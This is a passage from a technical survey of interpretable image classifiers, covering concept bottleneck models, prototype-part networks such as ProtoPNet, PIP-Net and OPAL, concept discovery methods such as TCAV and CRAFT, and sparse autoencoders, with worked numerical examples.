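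Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, automate the choice of concepts as well and allow any backbone. They

1. ask the language model GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to;
2. delete concepts that are too long, nearly repeat a class name or another concept, or get low CLIP scores on all the training images;
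3. train a linear layer on the backbone, so that each unit's scores follow CLIP's scores for one concept;
4. delete the concepts that the layer reproduces poorly, and fit a sparse final layer with 25 to 35 weights per class.

The third step compares two lists of numbers for concept $j$: the unit's scores $q_j$ on all the training images and CLIP's scores $P_j$. After rescaling both to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it maximises

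$$\frac{q_j^3 \cdot P_j^3}{\lVert q_j^3 \rVert\, \lVert P_j^3 \rVert}$$

where the cubes apply to each number separately. An image three standard deviations above the average enters with a value of 27, and an image one standard deviation above it enters with 1, so the unit mainly has to agree with CLIP about the images that show the concept most clearly.

Oikarinen and colleagues built the first concept bottleneck for all of ImageNet. It used 4,505 concepts and reached 72.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 76.1 for the original network. In one photograph, the model mistook a strainer for a poke bonnet, a type of hat, and setting the concept "a hat" to zero corrected the prediction. The researchers also edited the model itself by changing ten weights in the final layer, such as the weight of "a green color" for telling grasshoppers from crickets. These edits corrected 38 predictions in the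 validation set and made 17 correct ones wrong.

Oikarinen and colleagues still recommend human labels for specialised areas such as medicine, where CLIP is less reliable. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) combines human labels with those from a vision-language model. An expert labels as little as 1 per cent of the images, and a statistical model called a Gaussian process extends those labels to images with similar embeddings. The resulting concepts are more accurate than those from the vision-language model alone.

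### Selecting and checking the concepts

Language models generate many concepts that no photograph can show, such as "loud music" in one list for an image classifier. In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) therefore use an object detector to search for each concept and draw a box around it. They drop any concept that the detector never finds with enough confidence, and they use the detections as training labels. They also crop some images to a single box and train the model to report only the concept inside it. This should make a score for "red beak" depend more on the beak, a property known as grounding.

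*Language in a Bottle* (2022) focuses on choosing among the suggested concepts. Its algorithm adds concepts to a class one at a time, favouring those that separate the class from others and differ from the concepts already chosen. GPT-3's suggestions also determine the starting weights, so a concept it proposed for a class counts towards that class from the start of training.

As with Wong and colleagues' dense layer, the largest weights alone can be a poor summary of a concept model. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each bird species, 49 per cent of predictions changed for the label-free model and 81 per cent for *Language in a Bottle*. Only 0.12 per cent changed for their own model, which they had trained to use an average of five concepts per class.

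In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026), for example, a label-free model correctly classified a photograph as "frying", and the largest contributions came from sensible concepts such as "a stove" and "a kitchen". But 332 concepts contributed in total, and with only the top 25 the model predicted "cooking". The other 307 contributions added up to about as much as the eight largest.

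### Hierarchies of concepts

A flat list also doesn't reflect that people usually recognise a dog before its breed. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses two concept layers, each with its own class predictor. General concepts such as "has fur" lead to "dog", and specific ones such as "black and white fur" lead to "border collie". One regulariser encourages the two layers to have similar Grad-CAM maps, so that both respond to the same part of the image. Another penalises contradictions such as "cat" with "golden retriever". *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) also has two levels of concepts, one describing the whole image and the other describing patches, but both are used to predict the same flat list of classes.

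Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, find the finer concepts inside a trained concept embedding model. Suppose it has learned "contains vegetables". They collect the vectors for that concept from images where the model predicts it, and train a sparse autoencoder on them, a network that rebuilds its input from a few active features out of many. Some of these features may turn out to mean "contains onions" or "contains carrots", although nobody labelled either. They do the same for images without vegetables, and then train a new model with both levels. Its probability for the broad concept is

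$$\hat p = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\hat p^+ + 1 - \hat p^-\big)$$

where $\hat p^+$ belongs to the most likely finer concept that implies vegetables and $\hat p^-$ to the most likely one that rules them out. If these are 0.8 for onions and 0.1 for the strongest contrary concept, the model gives "contains vegetables" a probability of 0.85. A person can correct either level.

Other recent models change how classes and concepts are connected. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) takes its hierarchy from a vision-language model that represents images and text in a curved space, and trains no new parts. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives concept scores to both images and text descriptions of classes, then picks the class whose scores best match the image's. Someone can therefore add a class by describing it, without training a new final layer.

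### Captions as the bottleneck

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of concepts with ordinary sentences. A multimodal language model, prompted to describe colours, shapes and parts, writes five captions for each photograph. A program then removes the names of classes and broader groups, so "sparrow" might become "the object". A text classifier, which never receives the image, predicts the label from each caption, and the model averages the predictions.

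The researchers identify the concepts last. For each class, they delete phrases from the captions, measure how far the class score falls, and group the influential phrases by meaning. Nobody has to decide in advance which properties matter, and a person can correct the model by editing a caption.

The last step is harder to follow than it would be with a table, because the text classifier is itself a neural network with no fixed columns or coefficients. Cagliyan and colleagues call the design free of leakage because only text reaches the classifier. That rules out a hidden numerical channel, but even with the species name removed, the captioning model could still recognise the species and describe a typical specimen instead of the bird in the photograph.

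### Keeping only the concepts a task needs

Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, return to numerical scores but reverse the usual order and name the concepts last. They train a sparse autoencoder on the backbone's features, which gives a pool of thousands of unnamed concepts. They also train an ordinary classifier, the teacher, on the same backbone. The bottleneck then grows by one concept at a time:

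1. Find the images on which the bottleneck differs most from the teacher.
2. Find the parts of those images that influence the teacher but not the bottleneck, and shortlist the concepts that are active there.
3. Add the concept that best explains the remaining difference, and retrain the final layer.

To choose from the shortlist, they fit the teacher's outputs as well as possible with the concepts already selected and a constant, which leaves a residual $R$. With $a_j$ for the values of concept $j$ on all the images, its score is

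$$s_j = \frac{\lVert a_j^\top R \rVert}{\lVert a_j \rVert}$$

Suppose there are four images and one output, with residuals of 1, 1, −1 and −1. A concept that is active at strength 1 on the first two images scores $2/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. One that is also active on the third scores only $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$, because it would push the output for that image in the wrong direction.

Once the concepts have been selected, the final layer trains on lists of them cut off at random points, always keeping those selected first. It learns to predict from any number of concepts, so it can stop as soon as its confidence is high enough. It needed two concepts to reach 90 per cent confidence for a photograph of a gorilla, and 14 to reach 95 per cent for a difficult photograph of a polar bear.

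On five of six image datasets, AnyBottle used between 16 and 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier using the whole pool, and its accuracy was generally close to the teacher's. The selection procedure accounts for much of this. When concepts were chosen at random, the bottleneck needed an average of 231 instead of 145 and was still less accurate. The exception was the skin lesion dataset, where the teacher was weak and the bottleneck needed 135 concepts to reach 90 per cent of its own final accuracy.

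With so few concepts, naming each one carefully becomes practical. An automated agent can edit images to test whether a concept depends on colour or shape, and a person can check the proposed names. But the procedure selects concepts because they reproduce the teacher's decisions, whether or not those decisions rest on good evidence. If the teacher recognises gulls by the sea behind them, the bottleneck will probably include a concept for water, and a person reading the list would have to notice and remove it.

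## Deciding by comparison with prototype parts

Most concept bottlenecks use only named concepts, but people often recognise things by features they would struggle to name. Someone who can't describe a clay-coloured sparrow's face can still see that it matches the face in a photograph. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) note that radiologists similarly compare suspected tumours with typical images of tumours. Their network, ProtoPNet, classifies a photograph by comparing its parts with parts of training photographs. Training requires only class labels, so nobody has to list concepts or mark body parts.

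An attribution map shows only that a sparrow's wing mattered to the classification. ProtoPNet pairs the wing with a similar wing from a training photograph, so a bird expert can judge whether the resemblance is a good reason for the classification. The comparison is also part of the computation, because ProtoPNet uses only these similarities to score the classes for the photograph being classified.

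### How ProtoPNet scores a photograph

For each photograph, the network

1. computes a 7-by-7 feature map, with a vector $z$ of between 128 and 512 numbers at each of the 49 locations;
2. measures the distance $d = \lVert z - p_j \rVert$ between every one of these vectors and every prototype $p_j$, a stored vector of the same length;
3. converts each distance into a similarity;
4. keeps only the highest similarity for each prototype across the 49 locations;
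5. multiplies these values by the weights of a linear layer and adds them up to get a score for each class.

Each class has ten prototypes, which makes 2,000 for the birds in CUB. The similarity is

$$\text{sim}(z, p_j) = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \varepsilon}$$

where the small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the result finite when the two vectors are identical. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, identical vectors score 9.2, a squared distance of 0.02 gives 3.9, and a squared distance of 1 gives only 0.7. One close match can therefore outweigh five vague ones.

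To compute a class score by hand, suppose the feature map has just three locations and "clay-coloured sparrow" has two prototypes, a head and a wing.

| Location | $d^2$ to head prototype | Similarity | $d^2$ to wing prototype | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.02 | 3.93 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Wing | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 3.04 |
| Branch | 1.50 | 0.51 | 1.20 | 0.61 |

The highest similarities are 3.93 for the head prototype and 3.04 for the wing prototype. If both have a weight of 1, the class score is their sum, 6.97. Taking the maximum discards the location of each match, so the score doesn't depend on how the parts are arranged, much as in BagNet.

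Chen and colleagues show a match by enlarging the grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and drawing the smallest box that contains the highest 5 per cent of the grid's values. In one example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker had a similarity score of 6.499 for a head prototype of its species and 4.392 for a wing prototype.

A list of the most active prototypes may still be too short to guarantee the prediction. Suppose each species had three prototypes, each with a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the rest. The two scores above would give the woodpecker at least 10.9 points. But any prototype missing from the list could score up to 4.392, so another species could have as many as 13.2. If the next highest score is 2.0, no other species can exceed 6.0, and a list of three prototypes guarantees the prediction. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) builds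 explanations by adding prototypes until they rule out every other class. It also derives tighter limits from the distances between prototypes.

### How ProtoPNet learns its prototypes

Training has three stages. The first adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together, while the final layer keeps a weight of 1 between each prototype and its own class and −0.5 between that prototype and every other class. With $P_{y_i}$ for the prototypes of image $i$'s class, and $z$ ranging over the image's feature vectors, the loss is the ordinary classification error plus $\lambda_1\,\text{Clst} + \lambda_2\,\text{Sep}$, where

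$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \min_{p_j \in P_{y_i}} \min_{z} \lVert z - p_j\rVert^2, \qquad \text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \min_{p_j \notin P_{y_i}} \min_{z} \lVert z - p_j\rVert^2$$

The clustering loss encourages at least one close match between some part of the image and a prototype of its class. The separation loss is based on the distance from the image to the closest prototype of any other class, and its minus sign means that training increases this distance. This discourages prototypes for features that several species share, such as a plain brown wing, because photographs of the other species would match them too.

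The negative weights also help separate the species. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 for the head prototype of its own species and 1.447 for that of a Brewer's sparrow. With the initial weights, these two prototypes alone add $3.954 - 0.5 \times 1.447 = 3.23$ to the right species' total and $1.447 - 0.5 \times 3.954 = -0.53$ to the wrong one's.

After the first stage, a prototype is only a point in feature space, with no picture to show a reader. The second stage, projection, replaces it with the closest feature vector from any training image of its class:

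$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z \in Z_j} \lVert z - p_j \rVert$$

where $Z_j$ contains all the feature vectors from those images. Every prototype now equals the vector of a real training patch. This replacement could change predictions, but Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction survives if the prototypes move only a little and the two highest class scores are far enough apart. With ten prototypes per class, their formula requires a gap of more than 13.9 points, so the guarantee covers only rather confident predictions.

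The third stage refits the final layer and penalises the absolute size of the weights between each prototype and classes other than its own, which moves them from −0.5 towards zero. Chen and colleagues do this to avoid explanations like "this is a Brewer's sparrow because it doesn't look like a clay-coloured one". They can also delete prototypes whose nearest training patches come from a mixture of classes, since these prototypes usually show background.

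According to *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such models, researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable by design because its final layer is linear, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the data. The last reason has to be tested empirically, and *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) concludes that the prototypes of existing models often fall short of being meaningful.

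### Sharing prototypes between classes

Nobody can carefully inspect 2,000 prototypes, and many are redundant because related species have similar parts. The separation loss makes this worse. *ProtoPShare* (2020) points out that it can push two prototypes far apart in feature space because they belong to different species, even when they show the same thing. ProtoPShare therefore merges prototypes after training, using a similarity measure that depends on the training data as well as the prototypes. For example, the common yellowthroat and the prothonotary warbler can share one prototype.

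*Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (2021) introduces ProtoPool, which learns during training which prototypes the classes share. Each class has a few slots, and each slot starts with a probability for every prototype in a common pool. Training gradually concentrates each slot's probability on one prototype. ProtoPool also scores a match higher when the prototype's highest similarity is far above its average over the image. A prototype that responds weakly everywhere, as one for a general shade of brown might, therefore scores lower than one that responds strongly to a small area.

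ProtoTree, from *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020), arranges shared prototypes in a decision tree and needs about a tenth as many as ProtoPNet. Each branch depends on whether the photograph contains a part like the prototype shown. The paper calls the tree fully simulatable, the standard that Wu and colleagues set for their small trees. This claim is only partly right, because a person can follow the path but can't work out the similarities without running the backbone.

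### PIP-Net

Distances in feature space don't necessarily match what people see as similar. To reduce this mismatch, PIP-Net trains the network to recognise the same part in two altered copies of a photograph.

*Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes a network in which each channel of the feature map serves as a prototype, so there are no separate prototype vectors. At each location, a softmax turns the channels' values into shares that sum to 1. Ideally, one prototype gets nearly the whole share. The network then takes each prototype's highest share anywhere in the image and multiplies it by class weights that are never negative and mostly zero. Wienholt and colleagues compare this to a scoring sheet on which a prototype can only add points for a class.

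If $z'_i$ and $z''_i$ are the shares at location $i$ in the two copies, the alignment loss, as *Birds look like cars* (2025) gives it, is

$$\mathcal{L}_A = -\sum_i \log\,(z'_i \cdot z''_i)$$

With three prototypes, shares of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) have a dot product of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. If the second copy gives (0.05, 0.9, 0.05), the loss rises to 2.38. When both copies give shares of one third each, the loss is still 1.10, so training favours shares that are concentrated on one prototype as well as consistent between copies. The network could reduce this loss to zero by assigning every part of every image to the same prototype. A second term, the tanh loss, prevents this by penalising prototypes that appear nowhere in a batch.

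*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) explains that training begins with only these two losses, so the first prototypes represent general parts and don't depend on the classes. The classification loss is added later. PIP-Net also omits projection, so its prototypes no longer correspond to particular training patches. A reader has to infer what each one represents from the patches that activate it most.

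*Personalized Interpretability* reports that users often find some of these prototypes unclear, and adapts PIP-Net to their feedback. A later design, LucidPPN, processes colour separately from shape and texture, so a reader can tell which produced a match.

### Transformers and segmentation masks

In a vision transformer, the vector for each patch can contain information from the whole image, so it is harder to trace a match to one place. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) describes a transformer version with prototypes for the whole image and for local parts, and a loss that concentrates the local prototypes on varied regions of the foreground. Another version, ViT-Net, attaches a tree of prototypes to a transformer. The 2023 paper itself argues that a prototype should be an actual image patch, a condition that PIP-Net doesn't meet.

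Large receptive fields cause the same difficulty in ordinary networks, where a change outside the box around a match can alter its similarity. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) provides a systematic test for this. Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues (2025), in *ProtoMask*, try to prevent it by cutting the image up before the backbone processes it. They

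1. use a segmentation model, such as SAM2, to outline regions of the photograph;
2. crop the photograph to the rectangle around each region and enlarge the crop;
3. run the backbone on every crop separately, which gives one feature vector per crop;
4. compare these vectors with the prototypes as ProtoPNet does.

A prototype now comes from one crop, and nothing outside that crop can affect its vector. Meinert and colleagues keep ProtoPNet's clustering and separation losses and add a diversity loss that pushes prototypes of the same class apart.

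ProtoMask's prototypes covered more of the bird than those of the other models in the comparison, but they rarely matched the same body part from image to image. ProtoMask scored 6 per cent on a measure of this consistency, compared with 47 for ProtoPNet. The cause seems to be the segmentation, because SAM2 might outline the head in one photograph and the whole bird in the next. In a small sample of CUB, only about 9 per cent of its masks had a counterpart with the same meaning across images of a species. Many prototypes represented large crops of the entire bird. Restricting the receptive field makes it certain where the evidence is, but a useful prototype also needs crops that divide different birds in the same way.

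### ProtoQuant

Many prototype models retrain the backbone, and few have worked well on a dataset as large and varied as ImageNet. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) leaves the backbone unchanged and summarises its feature vectors with a limited set of prototypes, called a codebook. Replacing many possible vectors with a few standard ones is called quantisation.

The first stage uses no class labels. It assigns each feature vector $z_i$ to the prototype $c_{q(i)}$ with the highest cosine similarity, and then moves the prototypes to minimise

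$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \lVert z_i - c_{q(i)} \rVert^2$$

Each prototype therefore ends up near the average of the vectors assigned to it. Janusz and colleagues describe such prototypes as grounded in the training data, but this grounding is looser than in ProtoPNet, where every prototype equals the vector of an actual patch.

The second stage trains a new final layer. At each location, the model computes the share of prototype $m$ as

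$$p_i(m) = \frac{\exp\big(\cos(z_i, c_m)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{m'}\exp\big(\cos(z_i, c_{m'})/\tau\big)}$$

where a small $\tau$ makes the competition sharper. With $\tau = 0.1$ and three prototypes whose cosines are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the first gets 95 per cent. The rest follows PIP-Net: the model takes the highest share of each prototype over all locations and applies non-negative class weights.

Classes share the codebook, so a prototype that supports "daisy" can also match patches from other ImageNet classes. The model's accuracy on ImageNet was within three points of the original ResNet-50's. On CUB, altering pixels outside the matched region changed its predictions less than it changed those of older prototype models.

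Short explanations are harder to achieve without losing accuracy. With 3,000 prototypes and all the class weights, a version for CUB reached 87.8 per cent accuracy. With only the ten largest weights per class, accuracy fell to 67.2 per cent, much as it did with Wong and colleagues' dense layer. Further training after pruning raised accuracy to 86.1 per cent, and with five prototypes per class it reached 78.2 per cent.

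### OPAL

ProtoPNet trains its prototypes together with the features they have to match, and uses several extra losses to keep the prototypes from collapsing onto the same part. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) fixes the prototypes in advance. With $C$ classes and $m$ prototypes per class, the output space has $K = Cm$ dimensions, and each prototype is one of its axes. The prototypes are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others.

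A learned layer converts the backbone's feature map into $K$ channels $G_k$, one per prototype. At each location $(u,v)$ the channels compete through a softmax, and the model keeps the highest value of each:

$$A_k(u,v) = \frac{e^{G_k(u,v)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{G_j(u,v)}}, \qquad s_k = \max_{u,v} A_k(u,v), \qquad z = \frac{s}{\lVert s \rVert}$$

Each class $c$ has a fixed anchor, $a_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m p_{c,j}$, which points equally along the axes of the class's $m$ prototypes. The score for the class is $-\lVert z - a_c\rVert$, so the model predicts the class whose anchor is closest to $z$. Training has one stage and minimizes only the ordinary classification error.

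The anchor encourages the model to use several parts of the object. With five prototypes per class, evidence concentrated on one prototype gives only $1/\sqrt5$, or 45 per cent, of the similarity to the anchor that the same amount would give if spread evenly across all five. The softmax encourages those parts to be in different places, since two prototypes can't both have a share above one half at the same location.

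Carretero and colleagues tested this with a score that is 0 per cent if all of a class's prototypes peak at different locations and 100 per cent if they all peak at the same one. On CUB, the average was 1.7 per cent for the full model and 77.3 per cent without the softmax. In another test, they removed both the softmax and the maximum over locations. Accuracy dropped by just 0.6 points, so a designer who checked only accuracy would hardly notice that the consistency with which prototypes matched the same body part had fallen from 50.5 to 40.3 per cent.

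OPAL fixes how the channels combine into classes, but it learns the layer that computes them. That layer computes each channel by comparing the backbone's features with a vector of weights, and these weights take over much of the role of ProtoPNet's learned prototypes. Calling OPAL's prototypes fixed is therefore somewhat misleading. An axis also has no training patch attached to it, so readers must again work out its meaning from the patches that activate it.

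OPAL also doesn't share prototypes between classes. If 20 species have a red beak, each needs its own prototype for it, and at five prototypes per class, ImageNet's 1,000 classes need 5,000 channels. Every class gets the same number of prototypes, whether or not it has that many distinctive parts. When Carretero and colleagues raised the number from five to ten, some of the extra prototypes responded to the background.

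### Prototype explanations for a trained classifier

All these models replace at least the final part of an ordinary classifier, which may change its predictions. *EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025) adds prototypes to a trained classifier without changing any prediction. It applies to networks that average the feature map over all locations and then use a single linear layer.

A simple approach would treat each channel of the feature map as a prototype and display the five training images that activate it most. In an ordinary network, these images often have little in common, because several channels respond to the same thing and each channel responds to several things. EPIC therefore looks for a new set of channels. It multiplies the feature vector at every location by an invertible matrix $U$ and compensates in the final layer by replacing its weights $A$ with $AU^{-1}$. With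 $\bar z$ for the average feature vector,

$$(AU^{-1})(U\bar z) = A\bar z$$

so every class score stays the same.

EPIC chooses $U$ to maximise purity. For channel $k$ and one of its prototype images, it finds the location where the channel is most active, takes the feature vector $p$ there and computes $p_k / \lVert p \rVert$. A value of 1 means that no other channel is active at that location. For example, if $p = (3, 4)$, the second channel has a purity of 0.8. The matrix

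$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns $p$ into $(0, 5)$, which raises the purity to 1. If the original class weights were $(1, 0.5)$, this location contributed $3 + 2 = 5$ to the sum behind the class score. The new weights are $(0.5, 1)$, and the contribution is $0 + 5 = 5$.

Only $U$ changes during training. Because these changes alter which images activate a channel most, EPIC searches for the prototype images again every two passes, starting with 100 per channel and gradually reducing the number to five. It explains a prediction using the channels that contribute most to the winning class.

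Chen and colleagues argued against finding prototypes after training, because such prototypes take no part in the model's computation and may misrepresent it. EPIC partly answers this objection because its rewritten final layer computes the class score from the new channels. But purity only measures whether one channel is active at a time, and a pure channel can still respond to a mixture of things that no person would group together. Carretero and colleagues add that a method that leaves the backbone unchanged can't produce better prototypes than the backbone's existing features allow.

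## Finding concepts inside a trained network

Carretero and colleagues' objection applies to every method that leaves the backbone unchanged, but many researchers think large vision models have already learned plenty of useful concepts. CLIP and similar models were trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images, and they could hardly match the words "birthday party" to the right photographs without some internal feature for it. Searching for these features also avoids retraining. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) consider retraining a real drawback for anyone who already has an accurate network. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) add that when designers choose the concepts in advance, as in most concept bottlenecks, they can't be sure the backbone detects them.

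Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, called its activations, which can be treated as a point in space. Most of these methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, so an image with more stripes should lie further along the "stripes" direction.

### Testing a concept with examples

Kim and colleagues' method, TCAV, tests whether a concept that a person has in mind affects a class score. To find out whether a network's "zebra" score depends on stripes, they collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. A linear boundary between the two groups' activations gives a vector $v$ for stripes, as in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' later post-hoc bottlenecks, here scaled to length 1. Instead of building a new classifier from such vectors, TCAV examines the existing one. It measures, for each zebra photograph, how fast the zebra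 score rises as the activations move along $v$. With $f_l(x)$ for the activations at layer $l$, and $h$ for the part of the network that turns them into the zebra score, this is

$$S(x) = \nabla h\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which $S(x)$ is positive. Suppose the layer has only two units, with $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and a gradient of $(0.5, -0.2)$ for one photograph. Then $S = 0.30 - 0.16 = 0.14$, so a small step towards stripes raises the zebra score. If $S$ is positive for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9. Only the sign of $S$ counts, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every photograph gets a score of 1.

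Even a random set of photographs yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and accept a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This test removed some misleadingly high scores for the concept "dotted" in zebras.

Kim and colleagues used TCAV to show that, in two standard ImageNet networks, the concept "red" mattered for fire engines and "female" mattered for aprons, although nobody had trained either network to recognise gender. Thirty photographs per concept were enough to show that arms mattered for "dumbbell". The researchers also checked TCAV on networks trained on images with captions such as "cab" written on them. They measured how much each network depended on the captions by removing them and testing its accuracy, and the TCAV scores closely followed the results.

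In a network that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4, TCAV showed that a type of aneurysm typical of grade 2 also counted towards grade 1. The network did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2, and a consulting doctor wanted to reduce the weight of that sign.

A TCAV vector represents whatever its example photographs have in common, which may not be what whoever chose them intended. When Kim and colleagues used a vector made from photographs of chief executives to sort images of stripes, pinstripes ranked highest. TCAV also can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to test.

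### Discovering concepts by clustering and factorisation

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, automate the choice of concepts. Their method, ACE, works on one class at a time. It

1. divides about 50 photographs of the class into superpixels at three resolutions, to capture textures, parts and whole objects;
2. enlarges each superpixel to the network's input size and records its activations;
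3. clusters superpixels with similar activations and discards those far from the centre of their cluster;
4. treats each cluster as a concept and computes its TCAV score.

The most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues looked at 50 of the training photographs and found a jersey in 48. Across 100 ImageNet classes, keeping only the five most important concepts preserved roughly 80 per cent of the network's accuracy. They also pasted examples of each class's top four concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the classes, the network correctly labelled more than 80 per cent of these images, which fits BagNet's results.

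ACE puts each superpixel in exactly one cluster, so a patch can't be both "striped" and "furry". *CRAFT*, by Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), lets concepts combine. It takes random crops from images that the network assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong, and collects their activations in a matrix $A$ with one row per crop. It then looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries:

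$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - U W^\top \rVert_F^2$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of every concept in one crop. Neither matrix has negative entries, so the concepts can only add to each other. If a concept remains unclear, CRAFT takes the 10 per cent of crops in which that concept is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, which may separate the concept into simpler ones.

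To measure importance, Fel and colleagues multiply each concept's amount by a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1, rebuild the activations and run the rest of the network to get a class score $Y$. The importance of concept $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

where $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the other multipliers. This is the share of the variation in the score that remains, on average, when only concept $i$ can vary. Saturation affects TCAV's gradients, but matters less here because the multipliers can remove a concept almost entirely.

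CRAFT also draws a separate attribution map for each concept. When a ResNet-50 labelled an image of an astronaut on the moon "shovel", these maps linked the ground to a concept that looked like dirt, and the astronaut's legs to one that looked like the ski pants people wear while clearing snow.

### How sparse autoencoders work

CRAFT describes one class with fewer concepts than the layer has units. But a network that recognises thousands of things probably represents more concepts than it has units, an arrangement called superposition. A single unit then responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders try to separate them by using far more features than units while allowing only a few to be active for any one image. For an activation vector $a$, the encoder and decoder compute

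$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $z$ contains the strengths of the features, and the vectors $b$ are learned constants. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that belongs to one feature, and together these columns form the dictionary. Training needs no labels. In the original form, it minimises

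$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) traces sparse autoencoders to dictionary learning, an older field of statistics. Sparse autoencoders use the same sparsity penalty that Wong and colleagues borrowed from models for tabular data to prune a network's final layer. Wong and colleagues applied it to the layer's coefficients, which gave each class one short list of features for all images. A sparse autoencoder applies it to the features' strengths in each image, so every image gets its own short list.

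As a small example of a decomposition, suppose a layer has two units and the dictionary has three vectors of length 1. The last two columns give the inner product of each vector with the layer's activations for each of two photographs.

| Feature | Direction | Match with (1.2, 1.6) | Match with (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | (1, 0) | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Feathers | (0, 1) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Beak | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 | 1.4 |

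The activation vector $(1.2, 1.6)$ equals 1.2 of water plus 1.6 of feathers, but it also equals 2.0 of beak alone. Both descriptions rebuild it perfectly, but the strengths add up to 2.8 in the first and 2.0 in the second, so the penalty is lower for "beak".

The penalty also makes the strengths too small. If only the beak feature is active, with strength $c$, the loss is $(2 - c)^2 + \lambda c$, which is lowest at $c = 2 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the autoencoder gives 1.8 instead of 2.0. Top-k autoencoders avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest strengths for each image. If the encoder used the dictionary's vectors as its weights, with no constants, it would produce 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. With $k = 1$, only the beak's 2.0 would remain, and the decoder would rebuild the activations exactly.

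Suppose another photograph shows equal amounts of water and feathers but no beak, so its activations are $(1, 1)$. The beak feature still matches most strongly. The L1 penalty doesn't correct this mistake, because 1.25 of beak plus 0.25 of water also rebuilds $(1, 1)$, with a total of 1.5 instead of the 2 needed for one unit each of water and feathers. A sparse description can therefore rebuild the activations accurately and still list the wrong concepts.

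The trouble arises because the beak's direction overlaps with the other two. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that a single-step encoder is guaranteed to find the right features only if no two directions overlap much, and that real concepts may overlap a lot. It therefore studies multi-step encoders.

A larger dictionary of features can make finer distinctions, because one feature doesn't have to cover several concepts. Rao and colleagues, for example, found separate features for arch bridges and suspension bridges. But the number of units is fixed, so the directions of the features get closer together as more are added. A common choice is about eight times as many features as units.

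Vision transformers produce one activation vector per patch, and an autoencoder can process each vector separately. *ConceptScope* (2025) maps how strongly a feature activates on each patch, which roughly outlines the concept in the image. It then averages these values to get one score for the whole image.

### New penalties for sparse autoencoders

Top-k selection leaves part of the network unconstrained. A gull feature could have a moderate strength for every sparrow and just miss the cut each time, and the reconstruction error would never push it lower. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, therefore add a sparsity penalty after all, but apply it to the strengths before selection. With $a^{(i)}$ for these strengths on image $i$, $z^{(i)}$ for the ones that survive selection and $N$ for the number of images in the batch, one version is

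$$R_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big\lVert \mu \odot (a^{(i)} - z^{(i)}) \big\rVert_1$$

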